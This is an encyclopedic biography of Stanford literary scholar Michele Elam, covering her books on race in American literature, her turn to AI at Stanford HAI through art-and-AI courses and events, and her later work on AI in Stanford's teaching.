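# Michele Elam: a Stanford scholar of race and literature who turned to AI

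## Education and academic career before AI

Michele Elam is a literary scholar at Stanford University. She is the William Robertson Coe Professor of Humanities in the English Department and a senior fellow at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI), an interdisciplinary institute for AI research, education and policy. Her books are about race in American literature and culture. Since about 2019 she has also written and taught about AI, mostly how AI systems handle race.

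A program that analyzes faces may put each face into a racial category, and somebody has to decide beforehand which categories there are and who belongs in them. Novelists, judges and census officials made those decisions long before programmers did, and scholars of race and literature study how they made them. Elam's research starts from the view that the way people perceive and identify race affects health, wealth and social justice, according to Stanford HAI's profile *Michele Elam*. She also advises students concentrating in human-centered AI in Symbolic Systems, Stanford's program on minds, language and computers, according to Stanford University's *Michele Elam*.

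### Doctorate and first post

Elam published her early work as Michele Birnbaum, and her only traceable degree is under that name. Barbara C. Ewell, of Loyola University New Orleans, compiled a list of doctoral dissertations that discuss the novelist Kate Chopin at some length. It includes "Dark Intimacies: The Racial Politics of Womanhood in the 1890s", which Michele Amy Birnbaum wrote at the University of Washington in 1992. No reliable published source gives her undergraduate degree, or a master's if she took one. Stanford HAI's profile lists her offices and prizes but no degrees.

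Elam's later publications make it fairly secure that this dissertation is hers, though a matching name alone would be thin evidence. Two years after the dissertation, the journal *American Literature* published Birnbaum's *Alien Hands* (1994), an article on racial and ethnic difference in Kate Chopin's *The Awakening* (1899), a novel in which the wife of a white Creole businessman in Louisiana neglects her household and refuses her husband. The phrase reappeared in the title of a chapter, Birnbaum's *"Alien hands" in Kate Chopin's The Awakening* (2003), in her first book, *Race, Work, and Desire in American Literature, 1860-1930*. LoveReading's page for the book identifies its author as Michele Elam, née Birnbaum. By the time it appeared, she had worked on race and womanhood in the fiction of the 1890s for more than a decade.

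For the 2003 book Cambridge University Press gave her affiliation as the University of Puget Sound, a small private university in Tacoma, Washington. This is her first known academic post. No reliable source dates its start, or her move to Stanford, though the move can't have come later than 2004, when she won a Stanford teaching prize. An affiliation printed in a book may already be a year or two out of date when the book appears, so she could have arrived somewhat earlier. (Affiliations also linger. LoveReading still attaches Puget Sound to the paperback of November 2009, when Elam was running a program at Stanford.)

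### Directing African and African American Studies

Her first administrative job at Stanford was as director of undergraduate studies in her own department, from 2006 to 2008. In an author biography from about 2010, HuffPost listed the courses she was teaching in those years, including "Narratives of Slavery & Theories of Redress", "Mixed Race Literature & Theory" and "Race Theory in the Post-Race Era". The last title refers to the claim, common from about 2000 to 2010, that race no longer much shaped American life.

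In the middle of that term she also began directing the Program in African and African American Studies. Stanford set up the program in 1968 in response to student activism. Four days after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr., members of the Black Student Union took the microphone from the provost at a university convocation and read out ten demands, including courses relevant to Black students. Stanford University's *Our History*, the program's own account, describes these events and lists Elam as director from 2007 to 2010. Her first year was a temporary appointment. The program had been part of Stanford's Center for Comparative Studies in Race and Ethnicity (CCSRE) since 1997, and CCSRE's winter 2008 newsletter lists Elam, then an associate professor, as acting director, filling in for the sociologist Lawrence Bobo while he was on leave. CCSRE's spring 2009 newsletter lists her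 as director.

The change in leadership came at a difficult time. The financial crisis of autumn 2008 had reduced Stanford's endowment, and the center was preparing for a second round of budget cuts. That autumn, Elam's program and the center jointly offered a one-time course on race, class, faith and gender in the 2008 presidential election. The course was open to the public and regularly drew 300 or more people.

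Elam's larger project as director was "Race Forward", a three-year series of guest speakers and events that she had proposed to the university. The series covered faith in its first year, the environment in its second and human health in its third. Her program sought partners in fields that had not historically dealt with the study of race, or that had few scholars and students of color. Her successor, Arnetha Ball of the School of Education, added a fourth theme, race in education. Computing was not among the themes, but the series was an early version of Elam's approach to working with engineers, a decade before Stanford HAI.

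### Two named chairs

Elam has held two named chairs, and both titles still circulate because old web pages remain online after the appointments end. A named chair is a professorship with its own endowment. A donor gives the university money, which it invests, and the yearly return is spent on the holder's salary or research. The holder uses the chair's name as a title. The chair may be named after the donor or someone the donor wished to honor. When a professor leaves, the university keeps the money and appoints someone else to the chair.

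Bobo, a professor of sociology, held the Martin Luther King, Jr. Centennial Professorship in the winter of 2008. By the spring of 2009 it had passed to Elam, who was in English. The chair did not come with a promotion. CCSRE still listed her as an associate professor, the rank below full professor, and so did HuffPost about a year later. She was a full professor by about 2014, the approximate date of her biography on LoveReading, and she still held the King chair then.

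Her present chair is named after William Robertson Coe, a businessman who paid for the teaching of American studies at several universities. It is unclear when she took it up. Expertise Finder's *Michele Elam, Stanford University*, an entry in a directory of academic experts, dates from 2015 or later and lists neither chair. Stanford was calling her the Coe Professor in June 2018. She probably changed chairs between those dates, although the absence of a title from a short biography is weak evidence that she didn't hold it.

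The wording of her title has also varied. In an undated biography for an event, Stanford University called her Coe Professor "of American Studies"; current pages have "of Humanities" or "in the Humanities". A colleague in the same department holds another chair named for Coe, the William Robertson Coe Professorship of American Literature, according to Expertise Finder's *Nancy Ruttenburg, Stanford University*.

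### Modern Thought and Literature, and offices beyond the department

After her work in African and African American Studies, Elam was the English Department's director of curriculum around 2014. She then directed Modern Thought and Literature, a graduate program whose students combine literary study with work in other disciplines. The Expertise Finder entry lists her as director in 2015 or later, and she still held the post in June 2018. She also helped run the university outside its teaching programs. She chaired the editorial board of Stanford University Press around 2010 and later, while directing Modern Thought and Literature, was vice chair of the Faculty Senate, the elected body through which Stanford's professors govern academic policy.

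Elam held her national offices in the Modern Language Association (MLA), the main professional body for scholars of language and literature in the United States. The MLA has an executive committee for each field, and Elam was on the one for Black Literatures and Culture by about 2010 and later chaired it. She also served on the executive council of the American Literature Society, which is also part of the MLA. Her colleagues in African American literature had picked her to represent them, and she was already an established figure in the field when she joined the debate about AI.

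### The awards of 2018

Two prizes in 2018 recognized Elam's teaching and scholarship. The first was the Walter J. Gores Award, Stanford's highest honor for teaching. *Stanford's 2018 Cuthbertson, Dinkelspiel and Gores awards honor faculty, staff and students* (2018) praised her for lectures that demonstrate "the merit of interdisciplinary engagement with literature" and for treating art and creative expression as ways of shaping the world as well as understanding it. The second point is a fair description of what she would soon argue about artists and AI.

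Elam had won other teaching prizes before the Gores Award. According to Stanford HAI's profile, she received the St. Clair Drake Outstanding Teaching Award in 2004, 2006, 2015 and 2023. Drake was the founding director of the program she later ran. In 2013 and 2018, Stanford's undergraduate program in comparative studies of race and ethnicity also gave her a faculty award for teaching, advising and mentoring.

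Elam's other prize of 2018 was the Darwin T. Turner Award for Outstanding Scholarship, from the African American Literature and Culture Society. Turner was a critic of African American literature who edited a collection of Jean Toomer's writings in 1980 and co-edited a volume of essays on the slave narrative in 1982. Elam's profile does not link the award to a particular book or essay. It is separate from the College Language Association's prize, also first given in 2018, which goes to a single essay in the association's journal, according to its *Darwin T. Turner Best Essay Award* page.

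### Racial formation

The sociological idea of racial formation underlies both Elam's literary criticism and her work on AI. Michael Omi and Howard Winant set it out in *Racial Formation in the United States* (1986), which they revised twice. They came to define it as the social and historical process by which people create, live in, transform and destroy racial categories.

Omi and Winant argue that bodies vary continuously and that societies have drawn the lines between races in different places at different times, so race is not an essence fixed in the body. They also reject the opposite view, that race is an illusion that would disappear if people stopped believing in it, because a category with no basis in biology can still determine where a person may live, whom she may marry and how a doctor treats her. The process works through what they call racial projects, which are efforts that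 give race a certain meaning and, in doing so, help to distribute money, rights or power along racial lines. Both a segregation law and a campaign to repeal it are racial projects.

In 1890, for example, at the start of the decade that Elam's dissertation covers, the United States government told census-takers to sort people of African descent by fractions. A "black" person had three-quarters or more "black blood", a "mulatto" between three-eighths and five-eighths, a "quadroon" one quarter, and an "octoroon" one eighth or any trace. Census-takers couldn't measure this and mostly judged by looks. The fractions were gone by 1900. "Mulatto" returned in 1910 and 1920, then disappeared for good in 1930, when the government told census-takers to count anyone with any Black ancestry, however remote, as "Negro". Since 2000, people have been able to mark more than one race for themselves.

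The US census would have classified a woman with one Black great-grandparent as an octoroon in 1890, black in 1900, a mulatto in 1910 and a Negro in 1930. A descendant with the same ancestry could have marked both "White" and "Black" in 2000. These classifications changed because of politics, not ancestry. The option to mark several races, for instance, came after families of mixed background had campaigned for it through the 1990s. Civil rights organizations opposed them, fearing smaller official counts of Black Americans and weaker enforcement of anti-discrimination law. Both sides were pursuing racial projects in Omi and Winant's sense.

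The theory's critics include some who agree that race is a social creation. The sociologists Joe Feagin and Sean Elias objected in 2013 that it makes race look too fluid, as if any group might become dominant, and that it underrates how steadily white Americans have stayed dominant. The census partly supports them, because almost all of the changes described here reclassified people whom the government already did not count as white.

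Elam was using a related idea well before she wrote about AI. Her 2003 chapter on Chopin has an epigraph from the critic Kobena Mercer, who says the challenge is to make whiteness visible as a culturally constructed identity. This shifts the question from how a society made its minorities to how it made its majority. By the time she was lecturing on AI, she was using Omi and Winant's own term. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, advertised one of her talks as covering artists of color who work with AI and present race as racial formation, a social process full of political interests, where others see "self-evident categories or monetizable data points".

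## Three books on race in American literature

*Race, Work, and Desire in American Literature, 1860–1930* (2003) is about close relationships between black and white Americans that grew out of work, such as those between servant and employer, doctor and patient, or artist and patron. Elam, who published the book under the name Birnbaum, asks how each pair handled their racial difference and what each person hoped to get from the relationship. According to the publisher's description, she finds that people fought over race most fiercely in these relationships, which writers of the period often pictured as an oasis of racial harmony.

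The chapter on Chopin is one of four. Another discusses Frances Harper's *Iola Leroy* and William Dean Howells's *An Imperative Duty*, two novels of the early 1890s in which a doctor falls in love with a woman of mixed ancestry. The longest, about a third of the text, is about the poet Langston Hughes and his patrons. The argument is easiest to follow in the opening chapter, which is about a dressmaker.

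### The dressmaker and the First Lady

Elizabeth Keckley bought herself out of slavery in 1855 with borrowed money, which she paid back. In 1860 she moved from St. Louis to Washington, where she sewed for the wife of Jefferson Davis, soon to be president of the Confederacy, and then for Mary Todd Lincoln, who came to call her "my best and kindest friend". Mrs. Lincoln ran up debts of $70,000 with seamstresses, milliners and shopkeepers. Two years after her husband's assassination, she tried to sell her wardrobe to pay them off. Keckley helped, and the sale became a scandal. In 1868 Keckley published a memoir, *Behind the Scenes*, partly to clear her own name. Its appendix contained Mrs. Lincoln's private letters to her.

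Reviewers across the political spectrum hated it. The *New York Citizen* likened the book to opening other people's letters and listening at keyholes, and the *National News* published a racist parody. Keckley's publisher withdrew the memoir under pressure from the Lincolns' eldest son. The book destroyed the reputations of both women, according to the White House Historical Association's *From Slavery to the White House*.

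Earlier critics had explained the hostile reviews of Keckley's book partly by its genre, since it began as a slave narrative and had to follow the conventions of one. Elam, writing as Birnbaum (2003) in *Dressing down the First Lady*, noticed that the reviewers said little about slavery, which Keckley treated mildly, and a great deal about the Davis and Lincoln households. She thinks Keckley offended them by trying to make money from her intimacy with white employers, who expected loyalty and affection from black servants as well as sewing.

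Elam draws on Judith Rollins's study of domestic service to explain how a First Lady could confide in a former slave. Rollins argues that employers tell servants things they would hide from their friends, because a servant doesn't count in the employer's social world and won't repeat the secret to anyone who does. Each confidence therefore shows distance as well as trust. Keckley published Mrs. Lincoln's letters for the people her employer had assumed she would never address.

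Elam also finds Keckley bargaining in the memoir itself. One day in 1864 Mrs. Lincoln came unannounced to Keckley's rooms. Keckley writes that she never approved of such visits, and that it was more in keeping with a lady's dignity to send for her. Elam takes this show of deference as leverage. In her reading, Keckley appeals to the old etiquette to make the visit an imposition, for which Mrs. Lincoln owes her something. Keckley asks for the right-hand glove that the President will wear at the first public reception after his second inauguration, and she gets it. After another such visit she gets permission to bring a friend to hear Lincoln speak at the White House. Keckley called the glove a "special favor", never a payment, so Elam is inferring the bargain from the order of events. The inference is plausible because the pattern occurred twice, but it is far from certain.

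A later exchange is better evidence because both women write openly about money. After working for months on the sale of the wardrobe without full pay, Keckley asked for $500. Mrs. Lincoln, who called Keckley her only friend in her letters, offered to send her some of the dresses to sell. Elam connects the offer to a plantation custom in which mistresses gave clothes to enslaved women and expected gratitude. The offer was also strange because Keckley, a seamstress, had made the dresses herself.

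Elam grants that any servant who exposed a family's secrets would have caused outrage. Her case that race made the difference therefore depends on the terms of the attacks and on what white readers wanted to believe about black servants after emancipation. To show what those readers wanted to believe, she turns to *Monsieur Motte* (1888), a novel by Grace King, a white writer and committed segregationist. Its heroine, Marcélite, is a formerly enslaved hairdresser who secretly pays for a white orphan's schooling and invents a rich uncle to account for the money. King thus imagined a servant who would pay for the privilege of serving, whereas Keckley had asked her employer to pay for friendship. In one scene Marcélite doesn't arrive before the school's graduation, and the girls, with their hair undone, think they look black. Elam remarks that racial difference turns out to be "only a hairdo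 away", a comic instance of racial formation.

In a comment that reads as an endorsement, Kenneth Warren of the University of Chicago praised the book for showing that even apparently ideal relations across the color line never fully escaped "domination and subordination".

### Mixed race studies and the post-race claim

Elam's second book, *The Souls of Mixed Folk* (2011), turns from pairs of people to individuals whose race others can't easily identify. The academic field of mixed race studies covers people and fictional characters who identify with more than one race, and how schools, artists and the media represent them. From the 1990s, Yale, Vassar, Stanford, Berkeley and many other universities offered undergraduate courses in it, often because students had asked for them. Elam points out that the courses largely came before the scholarship. She also thinks they helped create the group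 they were meant to serve, since the classroom was one of the places where students came to identify as mixed race.

The field developed alongside the claim that the United States was becoming "post-race". Elam's conference paper *The New Kubla Khan* (2009) cites as early examples the critic Stanley Crouch, who was announcing by 1996 that "race is over", and Holland Cotter, who wrote in the *New York Times* in 2001 of a coming "postblack or postethnic art". She argued that people of mixed race had become the poster children of this supposed new era. Barack Obama then became the most famous of them. In *Why Obama is Black Again*, written after his inauguration, Elam observed that commentators had worried before his nomination about whether he went "beyond race", and that this worry had disappeared from the inaugural coverage.

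Elam answers such claims in the title of her 2011 book, which alludes to Du Bois's *The Souls of Black Folk* (1903) and its declaration that "the problem of the Twentieth Century is the problem of the color line". She had already taken the title of her first book's epilogue, "co-workers in the kingdom of culture", from the same work. The 2011 title came from a frame in Nate Creekmore's comic strip *Maintaining*, which had already made the joke on Du Bois. Sofia Samatar's review, *The Souls of Mixed Folk* (2012), notes that a reader could suspect Elam of trivializing a classic, but finds that she quickly deals with the suspicion. Elam wanted the title "to both evoke and unsettle expectations" about mixed-race people's "spiritual strivings", another phrase from Du Bois.

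The cover shows *Baby Halfie Brown Head*, a doll by the artist Lezley Saar with a brown baby's head on a plump white body. Elam kept the doll on her office desk and said no child would ever love it. She writes that Saar wasn't trying to show what a person of black and white descent looks like, according to The Human Experience's *Exploring the Popularization of the Mixed Race American*. The doll is an absurdly literal version of the idea that a person can be half one thing and half another.

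Elam argues against treating mixed-race people as proof that race no longer matters, and she begins with history. Americans have long had mixed descent, and many descend from women whom slaveholders raped, as Donavan Ramon (2013) notes in *Clearly Invisible Racial Passing and the Color of Cultural Identity*, a joint review of Elam's book and one by Marcia Dawkins. So the existence of a mixed child isn't by itself evidence of racial progress.

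She also objects to the idea that race is a free choice. Much of the teaching material of the period upheld a right to identify one's own race. Elam replies that this right is worth more to some people than to others, depending on their skin color and where they are. People may accept whatever a light-skinned student says she is, but decide for themselves what a darker student with the same parents is before she tells them.

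Some advocates went further and held that mixed-race people were a separate group whose experience fell outside the study of race. New Books Network's *Michele Elam, "The Souls of Mixed Folk"* describes this view as a step backward because it defines identity by percentages of blood. The 1890 census did the same with its categories of quadroon and octoroon. Elam's alternative is a tradition of people of mixed ancestry who worked for justice for all oppressed groups. She began her opening chapter with a remark by Obama, who worried about mixed-race people "feeling that you're special in some way" and losing touch with larger struggles.

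*The Concept of Post-Racial*, an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, argues that confident dismissals of the term "post-racial" address only whether racism has ended. Sympathetic users of the term had mostly asked other questions, such as how intermarriage changes the lines between groups, and why black immigrants have had relatively more success against racist barriers than African Americans whose families have long been in the country. This is a fair criticism of the wider debate. Elam wasn't inventing her opponents, since Crouch did say that race was over, but she can't learn much from novels and comic strips about why one group of immigrants does better than another.

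Elam's own evidence in the opening chapter comes from textbook covers. She examines those of ten books on mixed race, including *New Faces in a Changing America* and *Of Many Colors*, because people are taught not to look at covers. Some have stylized faces and others have photographs, mostly middle-class portraits of couples with light-skinned, well-groomed children. The couples are always a man and a woman. Elam argues that the publishers and editors, in trying to make one overlooked group visible, left out other families and equated visibility with political power. Anyone can check what the covers show, but it is much harder to tell from them how they affected students' ideas of race.

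She calls this critique provisional, and she credits the courses with making interracial marriage and transracial adoption more acceptable. The publisher describes the book as a "middle way" between scholars who hail mixed race as the solution to the race problem and scholars who fear it will wreck civil rights. Judging by the opening chapter, Elam focuses more on the first group.

### Jazmine and Huey

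A strip from Aaron McGruder's *The Boondocks* hung on the outside of Elam's office door. Jazmine, a mixed-race preteen, sits alone in a grassy field and laments that she feels different from everyone else, though her parents assure her that her background makes her special. Huey, the strip's realist, tells her, "You're black. Get over it."

Elam discusses McGruder together with Creekmore in a chapter whose title borrows two mock labels, "Halfrican American" and "Ethno-Ambiguo Hostility Syndrome". In a passage that Ramon quotes, Elam describes racial identity as something people negotiate in public. It depends on a person's social location, and also on the culture she affirms, the politics she commits herself to and the history she honors. Elam doesn't list feelings or fractions of ancestry. Jazmine, alone in a field, tries to work out what she is by consulting her feelings. Her parents encourage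 this by calling her "special", a word that describes a child's inner worth and has nothing to do with how a teacher or a policeman will treat her. Huey makes the question public again by telling her how other people already classify her and who else they put in the same group.

The strip angered some members of mixed-race advocacy groups, who thought Huey had dismissed Jazmine's wish to be biracial far too flatly. According to The Human Experience, Elam answered that she had put it up "somewhat as a provocation" and as an example of how popular culture was dealing with mixed race. That explains why she put the strip on the door, but it doesn't answer the complaint. The complaint has some force, because Huey's rule gives the same result as the 1930 census instructions, under which any black ancestry made a person a Negro, and because Jazmine should have a say in her own race if race is a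 matter of negotiation.

Elam's list includes affirming a culture and committing oneself to a politics. A person chooses to do these things, so Jazmine could arrive at "black" by her own acts, or at some other answer. Huey skips that part and speaks only for the half of Elam's view that concerns social location. He is useful to Elam mainly because he is so unimpressed by claims to be special.

### Passing after Jim Crow

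Racial passing means that a person of one race, generally an African American, presents as a member of another, usually white. Under segregation, passing could bring a better job or more safety on the street, but it meant leaving family behind and constantly risking exposure. Many people expected the practice, and the novels about it, to disappear along with segregation. "Passing is passé" was a catchphrase of the 1960s and was coming back into use by the time of Dreisinger's *Passing and the American Dream* (2003).

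Elam's chapter on passing takes three novels from around 2000 as evidence that the genre was alive: Danzy Senna's *Caucasia*, Philip Roth's *The Human Stain* and Colson Whitehead's *The Intuitionist*. In *Caucasia*, Birdie learns to pass as both black and white, and switches as circumstances require. *Talking the Talk* points out that she does this by changing how she talks as well as how she looks. In *The Human Stain*, Coleman Silk, a light-skinned African American, decides in the 1940s to live as a Jew and gains many of the privileges of whiteness.

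According to Ramon, Elam thinks these novelists revived passing as a form of "social inquiry". Earlier readers of passing stories tended to ask what the passer really was, but Elam is more interested in what the passer must do repeatedly for other people to accept the performance. A character who must learn an accent to be white shows the reader that white people have an accent, which is hard to notice otherwise. Elam doesn't assume that every novel about passing shares her politics. In her account, Roth put passing to a different use in *The Human Stain*, which is set during the scandal over President Clinton's affair. She calls its passing plot a "reactionary vehicle to critique political correctness".

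The chapter also bears on the post-race claim, since people would gain little by passing if race had stopped mattering. *Caucasia* supports this argument better than *The Human Stain* does, because Senna's story takes place after the civil rights movement, while Silk chooses to pass under Jim Crow, when race clearly mattered. Even so, a cluster of novels is better evidence that race still interested novelists than of how far it still governed people's lives. Elam later wrote the afterword to Godfrey and Young's *Neo-Passing*, a collection about passing since segregation that also covers white people who try to pass as black.

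Two more chapters apply the argument to other forms. The classic Bildungsroman, or novel of growing up, ends with a young person finding a place in society. In Elam's reading, the mixed-race heroes of Emily Raboteau's *The Professor's Daughter* and Senna's *Symptomatic* never do, although everyone around them sees them as the future. The last chapter pairs a play by Carl Hancock Rux with "The Racial Draft", a television sketch by the comedian Dave Chappelle in which racial groups pick celebrities the way sports teams draft players.

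Ramon found the five chapters "thoroughly researched and well-written" and agreed with their main point, that race remains prevalent because of biracial people, not in spite of them. The advocates who disliked the cartoon disagreed most sharply.

### Editing James Baldwin

A Cambridge Companion is a collection of new essays by specialists that introduces one author or subject. The editor chooses the contributors and usually writes an introduction. Elam's 2015 volume is about James Baldwin, who was born in Harlem in 1924, moved to Paris in 1948 and died in 1987. Most readers know him for his novels and essays of the 1950s and 1960s, such as *Go Tell It on the Mountain* and *The Fire Next Time*.

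Elam thought this picture was too narrow. Baldwin also wrote poems, plays and a children's book, and he doesn't fit neatly into the categories and periods of literary history, so critics had tended to simplify him. In her introduction, Elam presents him as one of the first black public intellectuals of the postwar years and disputes his image as an alienated expatriate. Though he lived abroad, she writes, he was "at the very center" of American debates over art, race and politics.

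She also credits Baldwin with seeing that race is "a daily formation", which people renew or resist in their most ordinary dealings with each other, according to Stanford News' *Stanford English professor shines new light on pioneering writer and activist*. The phrase also fits what she had found in Keckley twelve years before. When a First Lady calls on her dressmaker without warning and the dressmaker objects, the two women slightly change what a white woman may take from a black one.

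The volume has thirteen essays in two parts, the first on the forms Baldwin worked in and the second on his collaborations and influences. Several essays defend work that critics had dismissed. Jacqueline Goldsby argues that Baldwin made the late novel *Tell Me How Long the Train's Been Gone* formless to show how untidy human relationships are. Nicholas Boggs rereads *Little Man Little Man*, which most critics had considered a failed children's book, as a child's story for adults. Other essays cover Baldwin's poetry, his humor, his debts to jazz and to the sermon, and his house in the south of France.

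Douglas Field's essay is about the FBI's files on Baldwin, 1,884 pages that agents collected between 1960 and 1974. Field reads the files as a literary critic would. He finds that the agents were very interested in gossip but had little interest in the politics of Baldwin's essays or the meaning of his fiction. The files show how committed Baldwin was to the civil rights movement, but they also reveal a lot about the Bureau, a self-appointed guardian of decency. Elam said that Field had turned the FBI's "surveilling eye back on itself".

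The book came out in March 2015, after police killings of black Americans, including Michael Brown and Tamir Rice, had sent people back to Baldwin's writing and filmed interviews. Stanford News called it one of the first comprehensive critical studies of Baldwin in over a decade. This somewhat overstates its novelty, since Field had edited *A Historical Guide to James Baldwin* in 2009.

Rona Cran, reviewing *The Cambridge Companion to James Baldwin* in the *Times Literary Supplement*, most liked its attention to Baldwin's humor. Gianna Zocco, in *Amerikastudien*, found the essays uneven, as in every edited collection, but thought the number of original ones "astonishingly high". She and Elam differ a little over who the book is for. Elam names undergraduates among its target readers in the book itself, and she had told her contributors to cut the jargon so that anybody could read it. Zocco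 thought the chronology and reading guide would serve newcomers well, but that Elam's introduction would appeal to scholars who already knew Baldwin's best-known works.

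## How Stanford HAI brought her to AI

Less than five years after the Baldwin volume came out, Elam joined the leadership of HAI, Stanford's AI institute. Stanford founded it in 2019 to "improve the human condition", according to its mission statement, as quoted by the Hoover Institution. Its two directors were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy, a former Stanford provost.

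On December 1, 2019, HAI announced that Elam and the law professor Daniel Ho would become associate directors. Ho, whose lab helped government agencies modernize, would work with policymakers. Elam would bring in the humanities and arts, "particularly around issues of equity", according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Welcomes New Associate Directors* (2019). Etchemendy said the institute chose them for their backgrounds in the humanities, social science and law, and their record of working across disciplines. Li added that AI would affect people so deeply that it called for broader collaboration than any earlier technological revolution. Neither Etchemendy nor Li mentioned technical work on AI among Elam's qualifications. Her listed post closest to engineering was a seat on the director's council of Stanford's design school.

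Elam said she wanted to use the study of the arts, including art that AI systems generate, to "advance our understanding of the 'human' in human-centered AI". The word "human" needs study because designers may have only some humans in mind. *Artful intelligence*, Morrison's Stanford profile of Elam, gives the example of self-driving cars whose software doesn't recognize wheelchair users as people.

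In January 2025, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, interviewed Elam on the company's podcast. They discussed the cultural status of the arts compared with technology, and how engineering students were coming to study social and ethical questions. Elam's father was an astronautics engineer, and his career influenced her path from the humanities to technology, according to the podcast's page, Behind the Tech (2025). His work may explain why she was at ease among engineers, but the invitation from HAI better explains why she turned to AI when she did, after some fifteen years at Stanford.

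### The portrait on the bus

Elam had her own trouble with a digitally altered face long before HAI existed. When she was an untenured assistant professor at another university, probably Puget Sound, a photographer took her picture for the department's website and asked her to sign a waiver. She told Morrison that she hadn't felt she had a right to refuse or limit the use of the pictures.

Two years later her father-in-law saw her face on the side of a Boston bus, in an advertisement that presented her as a non-English-speaking student returning to school. The photographer had sold the pictures to Getty Images, a stock-photo agency, without her knowledge. Advertisers used her face to sell stocks and bonds and to promote a school for card dealers. Her face also appeared on a website for Harvard's LGBTQ alumni, although she had never had a connection with Harvard.

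She was most disturbed to find that someone had altered her skin tone to suit advertisers. When she tried to limit the sales, a marketing executive told her that her "racially ambiguous" look would help sell products. "White people won't be threatened by you," the executive said, and people of color would feel that she had "a little something" in her.

This sales pitch works only if customers care about race. Elam's face was worth money because white viewers and viewers of color could each classify it in a way that suited them, and advertisers could retouch it to change how a particular market would classify it.

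Elam herself connects the episode to AI. "They don't ask you to sign waivers anymore," she told Morrison, because companies can take faces from the web and use them to generate realistic portraits of people who don't exist. Elam could recognize herself on the bus and try to stop the sales, whereas someone whose photograph is one of millions in a training set will probably never find out how it was used. But that person's relatives won't come across a picture they recognize, as Elam's father-in-law did, because the generated faces belong to no one.

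Elam also describes a conference on storytelling and AI that she attended before she joined HAI. Many of the technologists there thought of storytelling as a way to "control the narrative" about AI, as a marketing department might. Elam, by contrast, values fiction because she thinks the best novels make readers stop, go back and consider more than one interpretation.

She did agree with the technologists that stories affect what happens to a technology. Her example in Stanford HAI's *How AI and Art Hold Each Other Accountable*, from August 2020, was Adam Mosseri, the chief executive of Instagram. An episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, about a society in which everyone lives by their social-network ratings, worried him enough that he experimented with removing "likes" from the app. Elam was sure he had already read papers on the risks of likes, and thought it had taken a drama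 to make him act. She was guessing about the papers, and he is only one executive. The anecdote probably explains the name of one of her courses.

### Courses, salons and a symposium

By the summer of 2020 Elam had developed a visiting artist program for HAI and was planning an undergraduate course on art and AI. She hoped the course would weaken what she called the "techie-fuzzy" divide, after Stanford slang for engineering and humanities students. It first ran online in spring 2021 as "AI+Activism+Art" and drew students from majors including computer science, art, English, and African and African American studies. Guest speakers included the activist Mutale Nkonde, who had campaigned with Amnesty International for a ban on facial recognition. Each student finished with a scholarly paper or a creative project.

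Isabelle Lee, a computer science student, made a podcast about 1960s microphones, which engineers had designed to reproduce men's voices accurately. The microphones made women sound shrill and less authoritative. Her example clearly showed the problem Elam wanted to study at HAI, since the engineers had treated men as the standard human and a listener could easily have blamed the women for how they sounded.

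Maddie Pilchard, an art student, had always thought of AI as "a scary, dystopian thing", but after the course she saw it as a tool that gives everyone access to making art. Both students appear in Stanford HAI's *Inside the Classroom* (2021), an article promoting the institute's own course, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what the rest of the class thought.

The course has had several names. Stanford HAI's profile of Elam lists two courses, "AI + Arts" and "Black Mirror: AI Activism". She has also taught "Black Mirror: AI, Art, Social Action" in Sophomore College, a Stanford program of intensive seminars. *Litany* (Liang, 2026), a poem a student wrote for that class, appeared in The Stanford Daily, the student newspaper. Elam told Morrison that when speakers visit, students want to know what talk of ethical design will amount to "when they show up as lowly interns at Apple or Google".

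Elam also organized events for people already working in both art and technology. In March 2021 she held a public showcase with Camille Utterback, an artist on the Stanford faculty, and Michael Rau, who teaches theater. It began a series of salons, monthly at first and later quarterly, where professors, students and visiting artists showed their work. Utterback said people working in both fields had trouble finding each other because they had no department in common. Elam wanted HAI to support ongoing exchanges rather than put an artist-in-residence in a corner "with some paintings on the wall to provide, literally, color", according to Stanford HAI's *Bridging the Arts and Technology at Stanford* (2021).

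Her largest event was the symposium "Creativity in the Age of AI", on May 24, 2023. She organized it with the computer scientist James Landay and HAI's Vanessa Parli, according to Stanford HAI's *Creativity in the Age of AI* (2023). On a panel about copyright and the future of work, the illustrator Steven Zapata described how hard it was to find jobs when clients could use image generators such as DALL-E. Morrison reports that DALL-E's makers had trained it on his art without credit, consent or compensation. Zapata had not been asked to sign a waiver, but his complaint otherwise resembles Elam's about the bus.

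The dancer Catie Cuan, who earned a Stanford doctorate in robotics that year, was far more hopeful about machines. She dances with industrial robots, including one that weighed 2,755 pounds, and calls the work "choreo-robotics". She began after seeing how much medical machines frightened her father as he recovered from a stroke, and she wants audiences to imagine living with robots without fear. At the symposium, Cuan moderated a panel on performance and Elam moderated one on disability activism and the arts. Elam and Landay also led the day's last discussion, on the future of the creative industry, according to Stanford HAI's agenda.

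On November 7, 2023, HAI announced that Elam, Ho and a third associate director, the political scientist Rob Reich, were becoming senior fellows. Elam had helped run the institute for almost four years. Stanford HAI (2023) credited her with the symposium, the course and a part in building the salons, but listed her as holding the King professorship, which she had left years before. One of the new associate directors was Ge Wang, a musician and computer scientist who had spoken as a guest in her first AI course.

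### AI in Stanford's own classrooms

Elam next worked on how Stanford itself should use AI. In March 2024 the provost, Jenny Martinez, appointed a committee to look for gaps in the university's policies. *Report of the AI at Stanford Advisory Committee* (Altman, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists Elam as a member. The committee had ten members, and its recommendations were not binding, according to The Stanford Daily's *Committee proposes ‘golden rule’ in AI use* (2025).

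On September 1, 2025, Elam began a three-year term as a senior associate vice provost for undergraduate education, with responsibility for AI. In the Stanford Report news article *Faculty appointed to VPUE leadership roles*, she said many people were wrestling with how AI can "or even should" become part of higher education.

The post includes leading AI Meets Education at Stanford (AIMES) with Cassandra Volpe Horii, who directs the university's Center for Teaching and Learning. AIMES supports instructors deciding how much AI to allow in their courses, and it publishes a library of what others have done. In one writing course, students may use AI to find sources and correct grammar, but may not submit text it wrote or read its summaries instead of the sources. Etchemendy, then a director of HAI, urged students in his seminar on the philosophy of AI not to let a chatbot help write their papers.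 He warned them that by the end of the term he would know how each of them thought. Both examples come from Stanford Report's *How Stanford educators are bringing AI into the classroom*, where Elam also said that educators faced "wildly conflicting information" about AI's possibilities and harms. She wanted AIMES to become a source of carefully vetted research.

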